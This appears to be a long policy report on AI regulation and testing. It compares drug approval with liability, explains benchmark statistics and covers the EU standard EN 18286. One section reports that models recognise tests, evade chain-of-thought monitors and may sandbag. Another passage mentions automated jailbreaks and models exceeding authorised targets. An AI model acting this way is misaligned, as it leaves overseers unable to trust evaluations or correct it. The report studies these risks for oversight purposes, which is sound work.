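### When approval before sale suits a technology

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what made the older systems work. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of FDA drug regulation, examines this in a 2024 essay, which he calls preliminary. He defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to experiment with a new product before marketing it and uses the results to decide whether to allow its sale. This excludes licences that require only a form and a fee, because they produce no evidence, and required tests where the regulator cannot refuse the product.

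This combination changes how companies behave. A regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company itself would need to launch, so the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would. Carpenter then lists the conditions that make such a system feasible. The main ones compare as follows:

| What the regulator needs | New drug | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A particular molecule | Cheap modifications can produce many variants, and each might count as a new product |
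| A responsible company | A sponsor that submits the application | The company that adapts or deploys a model may not be its developer |
| Known harms with measurable probabilities | Liver damage and other well-studied effects | Some of the worst possible harms have never happened |
| A view of development and testing | Companies must register drugs before human trials | A company can build and test a model without announcing it |
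| A manageable number of companies | Large, but small for any one disease | Small if development stays expensive, but potentially very large if it becomes cheap |

Carpenter sees two main obstacles to requiring approval for frontier models. Governments would struggle to enforce the testing requirements, and nobody has established indicators of catastrophic risk comparable to the side effects that researchers count in drug trials. He doesn't rule out approval, however. The large amounts of computing power that frontier models need could help regulators detect new ones, and companies might monitor each other.

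Carpenter suggests that governments could start with a lighter system, such as a requirement to register models and report harm. This would show them what evidence companies can supply, what extra information would cost and how often companies break the rules. Drug regulation developed this way, since the 1906 law let the government remove drugs from sale but not block them beforehand. Carpenter also expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, because no professions or industries depend on AI rules yet, as some do on drug approval. However, he warns that the most severe harms might have effects that are hard to reverse, so a government that starts with light rules may not get the chance to adjust them.

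The X-ray software from the previous section meets most of Carpenter's conditions. It has one maker, a stated purpose and errors that researchers can count. The AI Now Institute similarly finds that, for AI products in general, the FDA's approach fits finished applications much better than the models underneath them.

### Four differences between AI and older products

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. A drug trial can test whether a pill lowers blood pressure, but a chatbot may answer a tax question, write code and comfort a grieving person within an hour. The AI Now Institute doubts that anyone could identify all of a base model's possible harms in advance. One answer is for the company selling a medical or recruitment product to test it for that use, while the model's developer tests for a short list of severe dangers and documents the model for the companies that build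 on it. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a product built on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. This arrangement works well for products with a specific purpose, but it does not cover the ordinary advice people get from general chatbots.

Frequent updates are a second difference. KFF's *FDA Regulation and the Dynamic Nature of AI* (2026) is an interview with Brian Miller, a former FDA official, about applying a 1976 framework for medical devices to a technology that learns and changes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding so that it lapses automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as company governance periodically, review major releases as they happen, and use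 automated tests to watch for smaller changes. The FDA's plans for pre-agreed changes to AI devices use a similar idea. Updates therefore make a one-off certificate inadequate and are a reason for more testing. The practical problem is that companies frequently change their systems without giving outside assessors access to re-examine them.

AI's behaviour also depends heavily on the user. Other product standards account for user behaviour too, and the hair dryer standard exists because people drop dryers into water. But water is one known hazard, while users can keep inventing new ways to misuse a model after its release. Carpenter cites researchers who used one language model to find prompts that defeated another's safeguards, often in fewer than twenty attempts. Doctors and pharmacists control who gets many drugs, but chatbots have no similar protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend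 borrowing from penetration testing, in which security experts attack a computer system as a criminal would. Such tests can find weaknesses but cannot establish that none remain, so monitoring after release matters more for AI than for a dryer.

The lack of an agreed measure of benefit or harm is the hardest difference to overcome. Carpenter illustrates it with a simple model from insurance. If N(t) is the number of harmful events by time t, and Yᵢ is the cost of event i, then the total harm is:

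X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

In the simplest version, events occur at a steady average rate, and the harm from each is independent of the harm from the others. The expected total harm is then the rate multiplied by the time and the average harm per event. For liver damage from a drug, trials and decades of medical records provide both the rate and the average harm. For an AI model that helps someone release a biological weapon, nobody has a series of past events from which to estimate either. Carpenter also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

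As a remedy, he proposes "speculative pathology", in which people, perhaps helped by AI, describe in detail harms that have not happened yet, much as armed forces use war games. He adds that an imagined catastrophe should not automatically lead to the strictest rule. Speculative pathology would help a regulator decide what to test for but would not provide probabilities or a pass mark.

Drug regulators also began without good measures of harm. Pharmacologists had to describe the different kinds of poisoning before anyone could count them, and regulation developed alongside their work. Many AI harms can already be counted, such as missed tumours or job applicants whom a tool wrongly rejects, which narrows the problem further. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that their four categories of risk covered every case that involved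 frontier AI and serious harm. Measuring the benefits of AI may take as much work as measuring the harms. The AI Now Institute finds no consensus on what counts as an effective AI system. Without one, a regulator cannot weigh benefits against harms as the FDA does for a cancer drug with bad side effects.

### What approval costs

Drug approval provides some evidence about cost, but little that helps estimate the cost of approving AI. Carpenter notes that the main expense is the experiments companies must run beforehand, not the agency's decision. The cost of approving AI would therefore depend mostly on the tests required. An automated test that takes an afternoon would burden companies far less than a two-year study of patients, even if the same agency reviewed both.

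Ball argues that drug trials cost far more than they should and that the system has become hard to change. The FDA's methods measure average effects across large groups, while newer treatments may need to fit one patient's disease. The organisations that run trials have little reason to change a system that benefits them. Delay can also protect people, as it did with thalidomide in the United States.

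One way to reduce delay is to let a product onto the market sooner and require more evidence later, but drug companies have often been slow to produce that evidence. Carpenter cites a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Another study found that more than seven in ten commitments and reports for drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late by the end of 2020. Anyone proposing quick release and close monitoring for AI has to explain why AI companies would do better.

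Rules can also favour large firms, which can spread the fixed costs of lawyers and paperwork over more sales. The International Center for Law & Economics argues this about AI rules in general, and Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* observes that mostly large companies go through FDA approval. The AI Now Institute, which is much friendlier to regulation, agrees that the FDA shows how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. Limiting the heaviest duties to frontier developers would spare most small companies, though it could still discourage a new rival from joining the leaders. Carpenter's analysis suggests that the concentration critics fear would be harder to avoid, because approval is easiest to enforce when only a few companies make the product.

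*Out of Control* adds a constitutional objection. AI models produce speech, so requiring government approval before their release may be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. This objection applies less strongly to a duty to test a medical product or report an incident than to a general power to block language models.

### The case for relying on liability and existing regulators

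Several recent writers argue that governments should rely mainly on existing law. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026) opposes a reported federal plan to review new models, predicting that it would improve security little and harm innovation and competition considerably. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises the legal scholar Catherine Sharkey's view that liability adapts well to new technology because agencies can learn from failures as they occur instead of predicting them all.

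Ball gave the strongest version in his debate with Tegmark. He is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and his argument runs as follows:

1. A safety regulator needs specific statements that a company can prove. Aviation officials do not ask for proof that an aircraft will never crash. They ask whether its parts, and the companies that make them, meet technical standards. Nobody can yet write equivalent statements for a system as general as a frontier model.
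2. A regulator for such a general technology would probably acquire very broad powers. Businesses and workers whom AI threatens would then use it to block changes that benefit everyone else, for example by demanding proof that a model will not cause job losses.
3. Governments don't license transistors or software in general, although both have contributed to deaths. They regulate particular uses. For biological weapons, they can control laboratories and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders.
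4. Developers are already liable if they cause harm through reckless or grossly negligent conduct. Courts can deal with the first cases, and standards can follow from experience, whereas standards that officials write beforehand tend to be unrealistic and burdensome.
5. Approval systems lock in the assumptions of their time, as he believes the FDA has done. Since the costs are large and lasting, people who want such a system must first show that the danger justifies it.

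The third step is persuasive for many products. A bank that uses AI still has a banking regulator, and the FDA can judge a diagnostic tool by its results. But existing regulators have authority over particular uses, and a general chatbot may have no regulator for most of what it does. Liability has a different weakness, because people cannot sue over injuries they do not know about, and rejected applicants may never learn that a tool misjudged them.

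Ball concedes that liability also fails for extreme risks. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the company and leave most of the loss uncompensated. He thinks targeted rules make sense for such risks. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, because he doubted that the models of the time were leading towards such dangers. He changed his mind after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering and did much better at biology and hacking. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a narrower bill. He told Tegmark that he would welcome a test for such dangers if experts could specify one with an acceptable threshold, though he did not think it would need a law. Brundage and colleagues' paper also lists him as an author, though it states that authorship does not imply agreement with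 every claim.

### Equal rigour in proportion to risk

Applying identical rules to AI and other products would not work. Other products are already regulated differently from one another. In Europe, a manufacturer may certify an electrical appliance on its own, which would be a poor way to approve a cancer drug. Drug-style approval also requires a product that can be defined and harms that can be counted, and frontier models often meet neither condition.

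Liability and existing regulators are not enough on their own either, because they miss hidden injuries, uses that no regulator covers and disasters too large for any company to pay for. Testing AI as rigorously as other products of similar risk holds up better against the objections, and people on both sides come close to accepting it. Tegmark would leave most AI to the traditional approach of learning from mistakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, also supports grading medical AI by risk. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a similar compromise proposed by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner. He wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices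 or leaving them unregulated.

A translation app would need little beyond ordinary liability. AI that reads X-rays should meet the same standard of evidence as any other diagnostic device, and the objections do not justify a lower one. For frontier models, proportionate duties today would be outside audits of the developer, tests for specific severe dangers and mandatory incident reporting. These would still fall short of the scrutiny a new aircraft receives. Brundage and colleagues say that the two most demanding of their four audit levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

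Until better tests exist, Ball would require supporters of regulation to prove danger first, while Tegmark would require developers to prove safety. Ball's rule is reasonable where a court can compensate the victims and a company can fix the product. It is much weaker for a harm like the pandemic in his example, because the disaster itself could be the first clear proof of danger.

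## What current tests of AI can and cannot show

Developers and researchers mostly test AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is good evidence of how a model did on those questions or tasks, but much weaker evidence that a product will behave acceptably when millions of people use it.

### What a testing norm contains

A testing norm is a set of rules that lets someone use a test to accept or reject a product. It needs five things:

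1. A defined quantity, such as the share of visible lung tumours that X-ray software misses.
2. A procedure that fixes the cases, the product's settings and the method of grading.
3. A stated uncertainty, meaning how far the result could be from the true value.
4. A pass mark.
5. A rule for retesting, which specifies what changes to the product void the result and how many attempts a failing product gets.

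AI tests usually have a procedure, though an outsider often couldn't repeat it. The other four items are frequently weak or missing.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, which is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing the benchmark is meant to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Their main findings were:

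| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition, among those that give one | 47.8% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Choose questions only by random sampling | 7.0% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Give evidence that they measure what they claim to | 53.4% |

People disagree about what terms like "harmlessness" mean, so two benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness could rank the same models differently without either containing a mistake.

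Even when a test clearly defines what it measures, its scores may not support broader claims. The reviewers judged GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, to be a generally valid test of grade-school maths. But people have also cited its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, a broader claim. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

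The review's percentages are rough. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). But this disagreement is unlikely to explain a figure as low as 16% for statistical comparison. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024.

### How many trials a safety claim needs

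Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Testers cannot observe the true rate, so they run trials and ask how likely the result would be if the claim were false. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the testers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

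(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one failure does occur, the testers need more trials, because they now have to show that a result of one failure or none would be unlikely at the claimed limit. The approximate numbers are:

| Claim: failure rate below | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Daily failures at that rate, with 10 million uses a day |
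|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 10 |

A company can run 3,000 trials cheaply if a computer can grade the answers. But if one doctor had to read three million answers at one minute each, the job would take nearly 28 years, assuming 1,800 working hours a year.

A good product can also fail a small test. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the claim requires. A test that allows no failures in 3,000 trials would still reject it about 26% of the time. If the test instead allowed one failure in 4,740 trials, the model would pass about 92% of the time, and the evidence for the claim would be just as strong.

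Unlimited retries create the opposite problem. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. But if a developer submits ten versions with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A norm therefore has to limit attempts or require developers to report all of them.

A claim of zero failures means little without the number of trials. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol running without its production safeguards. A fairly small test could establish a difference that large, but zero failures in 100 trials, for example, would still be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 3%. Six days after publishing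 the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Aviation has the same difficulty with rare disasters. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a single aircraft would have to fly for more than 340,000 years to show this. Engineers therefore combine testing with analysis of how each part can fail and what backup takes over. Nobody can yet analyse a language model in comparable detail, so its developers have to rely more on testing.

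### Why test questions are a poor sample of real use

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and are drawn at random from the situations that matter. Test questions rarely meet either condition.

Many benchmarks use whatever questions are easy to obtain, and Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. Their example is AIME, an American maths competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's score does not predict how well it will handle larger numbers. A proper random sample of questions for a chatbot would come from its conversation logs, but the company holds these and they contain private information.

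Other authors look for questions that models get wrong. This is a sensible way to find faults, as crash tests are for cars, but it doesn't show how often faults occur in ordinary use, where people don't choose their questions that way.

Questions within a test also tend to be similar. If a researcher writes 30 templates and changes the names and numbers to make 3,000 questions, a model that has trouble with one template may fail a hundred questions for the same reason. The 3,000 questions therefore provide much less information than 3,000 unrelated conversations would. Repeating one question many times has a similar drawback, although it shows whether the model answers consistently.

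### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. They grouped the prompts into 136 families of four, with small changes of wording, names or layout within each family. They gave each prompt six times to each of 18 models, without search or other tools.

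The usual score is the share of single attempts that are correct. The researchers also estimated the chance that four attempts at a prompt would all be correct. If c of the six attempts were correct, this is the number of ways to pick four correct attempts divided by the number of ways to pick any four:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

A model that answers a prompt correctly in five of six attempts has a single-try score of 83% but a consistency score of 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the consistency scores of a family's four prompts gives the chance that all sixteen attempts, four per prompt, succeed. One wrong answer in 24 attempts therefore lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%.

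The table shows six of the models. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The first two columns of scores use each model's highest tested setting.

| Model | One attempt correct | All sixteen correct | All sixteen correct, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
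| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when all sixteen attempts had to be correct. Requiring sixteen correct answers in a row lowers any score, so the drop does not mean the models were worse than they had seemed. But the results show that small differences in single-attempt accuracy matter a great deal to a business that runs the same task all day. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on sixteen.

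These figures do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts. The results also do not show that people are more reliable. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly on a single try, a lower score than the best models achieved, and they did not take the sixteen-attempt test.

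In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three produced 11 in total. A tester who had left out the difficult version would have reported that nearly every model could do the task. A company that uses a second model to check the first may also find that both make the same mistake.

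Kelly and colleagues allow for this clustering when they calculate uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the study, scored 92.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points, so its true score could plausibly be between 88% and 97%. If a standard required 90%, this test would not show whether the model had passed.

### How small changes of method move a score

Government testers have had the same problem. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, began joint tests to find out whether its members could get comparable results. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first in November 2024, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its ability in several languages.

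A second exercise, led by Singapore, tested two models in ten languages with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The results also depended on the grader, because a language model did not always judge the answers as human reviewers did. The participants concluded that they needed translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human graders. A third exercise, in 2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Testing of agents was so new that the participants focused on problems with the method instead of comparing the models.

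*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model's effort setting can greatly affect its score. Turning Claude Sonnet 5.5 down from maximum to low effort cut its sixteen-attempt score from 67.6% to 35.3%, while Gemini 4 Neon's score hardly changed. The effect also varied by type of question. Low effort reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3.1 points on vision tasks. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report very different scores for the same model if they tested it at different settings.

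Rules for counting refusals have a smaller effect. Kelly and colleagues treat a refusal as a failure because the questions are harmless. If they had counted refusals and cut-off answers as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0%, and Claude Fable 5.2 would have moved ahead of GPT-6.1 Terra. In a medical test, though, a refusal might be the best answer. The standard has to specify how refusals are counted before anyone sees the results.

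Companies can exploit this freedom when they test their own models. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores, and that some experts suspected "benchmaxxing", the practice of rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that the system card contained barely any details of OpenAI's internal test for invented facts. It omitted even the number of questions, so readers could not calculate the uncertainty themselves.

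### Who decides what counts as passing

A pass mark depends on how much harm people will accept in return for a product's benefits. *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions and may not be equipped to. For instance, a standard for bias audits might need a limit on how much a system's accuracy can differ between racial groups.

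Many standards describe how to measure a risk but not how much of it is acceptable, so laws or regulators have to set the limit. NTIA sees an advantage in such standards because they go out of date less quickly. But it warns that buyers and governments cannot assume that a company that follows one has reduced its risks to an acceptable level.

China sets numerical pass marks for some AI services. Elsewhere, developers of frontier models mostly set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity and its "High" category for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response and then released the model. The company therefore uses its categories to help decide which protections a model needs, but the categories don't set a limit on how often those protections can fail.

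### Models that recognise a test

A hair dryer works the same way in a laboratory as in a bathroom, but some car makers have sold cars that ran differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because its training data can include descriptions of AI tests and many test scenarios look artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes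 out before it answers.

OpenAI also studies a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario it has been given. The company says metagaming is harmless in itself but is a prerequisite for evading monitoring, and that this reasoning may not stay visible in the chain of thought as training continues. Fewer visible signs could therefore mean that a model has stopped reasoning about tests, or only that it no longer writes the reasoning down.

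Signs that a model has detected a test weaken the evidence from a clean result, though they do not prove that the model would behave differently in real use. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, 3,000 trials without a failure, or even a million, show only that it behaves well in tests.

The error can also go the other way if a model does badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises this possibility because the new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on some of OpenAI's biology tests. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside group that assesses biological risks, also found mixed changes in the model's abilities. Scores alone cannot show whether a model did badly on purpose or for a more ordinary reason, such as a change in training.

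The European Union responded to the Volkswagen scandal partly by measuring emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. For AI, the closest equivalents are tests that look like ordinary work and checks on a model's behaviour after release. Developers are better placed than outsiders to do both, because they have the records of real use.

### Products that change after the test

SecureBio's assessment shows how much a model can change in the weeks before its release. The group received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and tested several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that screen for dangerous biology. That version rarely refused when SecureBio asked for help evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused under similar conditions.

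SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the test, and released the model to the public on November 17. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The test found a weakness in one layer of protection in time for OpenAI to fix it. It also shows that a result for "GPT-6.2 Astra" means little unless readers know which version and safeguards the testers used.

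AI products continue to change after release. Brundage and colleagues point out that both the model and the software around it can change, and that users may start to behave differently even if the company changes nothing. Companies also sometimes retire a model altogether. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their questions but had to leave it out of the final results because Google had retired it by then and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

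A retesting rule for AI would need to list the changes that void a test result. New model versions and changes to the safeguards are obvious examples. The rule should probably also cover changes to reasoning effort, since a company could lower the default setting to save money and make the product much less reliable without changing the model. The FDA's advance plans for changes to AI medical devices are the nearest existing example, but no general retesting rule applies to chatbots.

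### What researchers can already measure well

Some AI products have had good tests for years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested companies' face recognition software since 2002 and publishes the results, as NTIA describes. The two main errors are matching photographs of two different people and failing to match two photographs of the same person. NIST runs every company's software on the same images and keeps many of them secret, so companies cannot train on those. The tests have also revealed differences in accuracy by race and gender.

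Face recognition is easy to test because the task is narrow, each question has a right answer, and testers can collect large numbers of realistic cases. Several other uses of AI meet these conditions at least in part:

| Property | What testers can count | What a standard would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours on X-rays | Tumours missed and false alarms, checked against confirmed diagnoses | Cases from varied hospitals, and a pass mark for each use |
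| Turning speech into text | Wrong, missing and added words | Agreed recordings that cover different accents and noise levels |
| Equal treatment by a hiring tool | The share of each group that the tool selects | A limit on the difference, and evidence that the tool picks suitable people |
| Refusing known dangerous requests | Requests that the model answers | A regular supply of new requests, since users will invent their own |
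| Consistency on a routine office task | Repeated attempts that fail | A random sample of the real task, and a rule for retesting after updates |

New York City's bias audits already use the measure in the third row. Auditors compare how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes and racial groups, but the law sets no ratio the tool must meet. Legislators could add one without waiting for advances in AI research.

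Developers could also use some of these tests on general chatbots. A developer cannot sample everything that people might ask, but it could measure how often its chatbot gives the wrong dose of a common painkiller by asking several thousand varied questions and comparing the responses with answers agreed on by doctors. If it asked 3,000 suitably independent questions and found no errors, it could support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 for that kind of question. The result would not apply to the chatbot's legal advice, and it would no longer apply to dosing questions once the company changed the model.

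## The stages from a test method to a recognised standard

Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on 3,000 questions about painkiller doses and finds no errors. A rival can choose easier questions, grade the answers more gently and publish the same result. Buyers can compare the two products only if both companies follow one recognised method. In established industries, a method gets to that point in roughly nine stages:

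| Stage | What goes in | Who does it | How long it takes | What shows it is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement research | Studies of how to measure a property | Universities, companies, government laboratories | Often years | Two laboratories get comparable results |
| Shared practice | Competing methods | Testers and developers | No fixed period | Most testers report the same measure in the same way |
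| Draft | The best available methods | A working group of experts | 29 months for EN 18286 | A complete text, ready for outsiders to read |
| Public comment | The draft | National standards bodies, which collect comments | Usually 12 weeks | Replies to the comments |
| Consensus vote | The revised draft | National standards bodies | Usually 8 weeks | The required majority |
| Publication | The approved text | The standards body | Weeks to months | A numbered document on sale |
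| Trained and accredited assessors | The standard, training and trial audits | Assessment firms and accreditation bodies | No fixed period | Accreditation that names the standard |
| Recognition in law | The standard and the law it supports | A regulator or government | 3 months for EN 18286 | A citation in law or in an official journal |
| Revision | Experience, complaints and new research | The committee that wrote the standard | A review at least every five years is usual | A new edition that replaces the old one |

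The comment and voting periods are the usual ones at CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards. EN 18286 is the first standard they wrote to support the EU AI Act.

The stages can overlap or come in a different order. When UL first required immersion protection in hair dryers, new bathroom outlets offered similar protection, so UL's committee was writing down what engineers already knew how to build and test. The EU asked for AI standards while researchers still disagreed about how to measure several of the properties it wanted the standards to cover. The drafting committee therefore had to settle questions that are normally settled earlier, through research and shared practice.

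### Which AI topics are ready

In *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024), Apollo Research argued that AI evaluation was still a young field and needed more rigorous methods before it could support high-stakes decisions. It cited a study in which changing a prompt's formatting, such as spacing and punctuation, shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A written test method therefore has to specify the prompt's formatting as well as the model's settings.

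NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (AI 100-5, 2024) sorts topics by how urgently people need a standard and whether the science can support one. It lists terminology, testing methods and risk management among the topics that are ready, and explaining why a model produced a particular output among those that need more groundwork.

Placing testing methods in the ready group looks optimistic given Apollo's account, but some parts of testing are closer to ready than others. A committee could already write rules for reporting the number of trials, the model's settings and the uncertainty of the result, but it would find it much harder to define what counts as a harmless answer.

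Progress since 2024 has mostly been on the first kind of problem. Government AI institutes have run joint tests and described where their methods differed, and Kelly and colleagues calculated uncertainty in a way that accounts for related questions. NIST has also begun to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it offers to standards bodies as a starting point.

### EN 18286, from request to legal recognition

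The history of EN 18286 shows which stages take time. CEN and CENELEC assigned the standard to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they had set up in June 2021 to write AI standards. Marcelin's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, records the Commission's request and the deadlines the committee missed. The later dates come from the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

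| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | The Commission amends the request and extends the deadline to August 2025, which the committee also misses |
| 30 October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes out for public enquiry |
| 11 June 2026 | The approval vote closes |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect after the Official Journal publishes the Commission's decision |

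The process took 41 months, and for 29 of them the public had no draft to comment on. For the first 14 months the committee also worked from an unfinished law, because the Commission sent its request before Parliament and the member states had agreed on the final AI Act.

The Commission follows the drafting of the standards but does not write them. Seven of its officials are observers and counsellors in JTC 21, according to the Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft then in progress. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

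A standard adopted by CEN and CENELEC gains legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission first assesses the final text, using a checklist it agreed with the two bodies for outside consultants. The text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and let a company show compliance in a way that can be objectively verified. Even after the standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

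A Council of the EU document explains that anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, which national standards bodies run. Only the national bodies take part in the vote.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 is a management-system standard. It tells a company that provides AI systems how to organise its work so that it complies with the AI Act, and in particular with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The October 2025 draft defines quality, in this context, as compliance with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. Its clauses cover the following work, among other things:

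- who in the company is responsible for compliance, and what training they need
- how the company designs its systems, checks them and manages its data
- how it handles suppliers and later changes to a system
- how it monitors systems after sale and reports serious incidents

The standard sets no level of performance. It applies to companies of every size and sector, and no single error rate would suit exam grading, credit scoring and the recruitment tool from the earlier example. The recruitment company must have a procedure for checking its ranking tool and keep records of the results. Another standard, or the company itself, would have to set how many suitable applicants the tool may wrongly reject.

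EN 18286 gives companies a recognised way to meet Article 17, which they lacked before October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* states that the standard "changes everything", but a company that follows it still has to show by other means that its product is accurate, robust and secure.

The European consumer organisation ANEC, which took part in the drafting, is also positive about the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, and as likely to strengthen safeguards for consumers. Better processes probably prevent some failures. For instance, an assessor can verify that a company follows its procedure for monitoring complaints, and such a procedure should reveal faults sooner. But the effect on the product is indirect, and nobody has yet had time to measure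 it.

### International standards

The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, has a similar scope. ISO and the IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published it in December 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and impacts, choose controls and keep improving its management system. An organisation can get a certificate for meeting the standard, as it can for ISO 9001.

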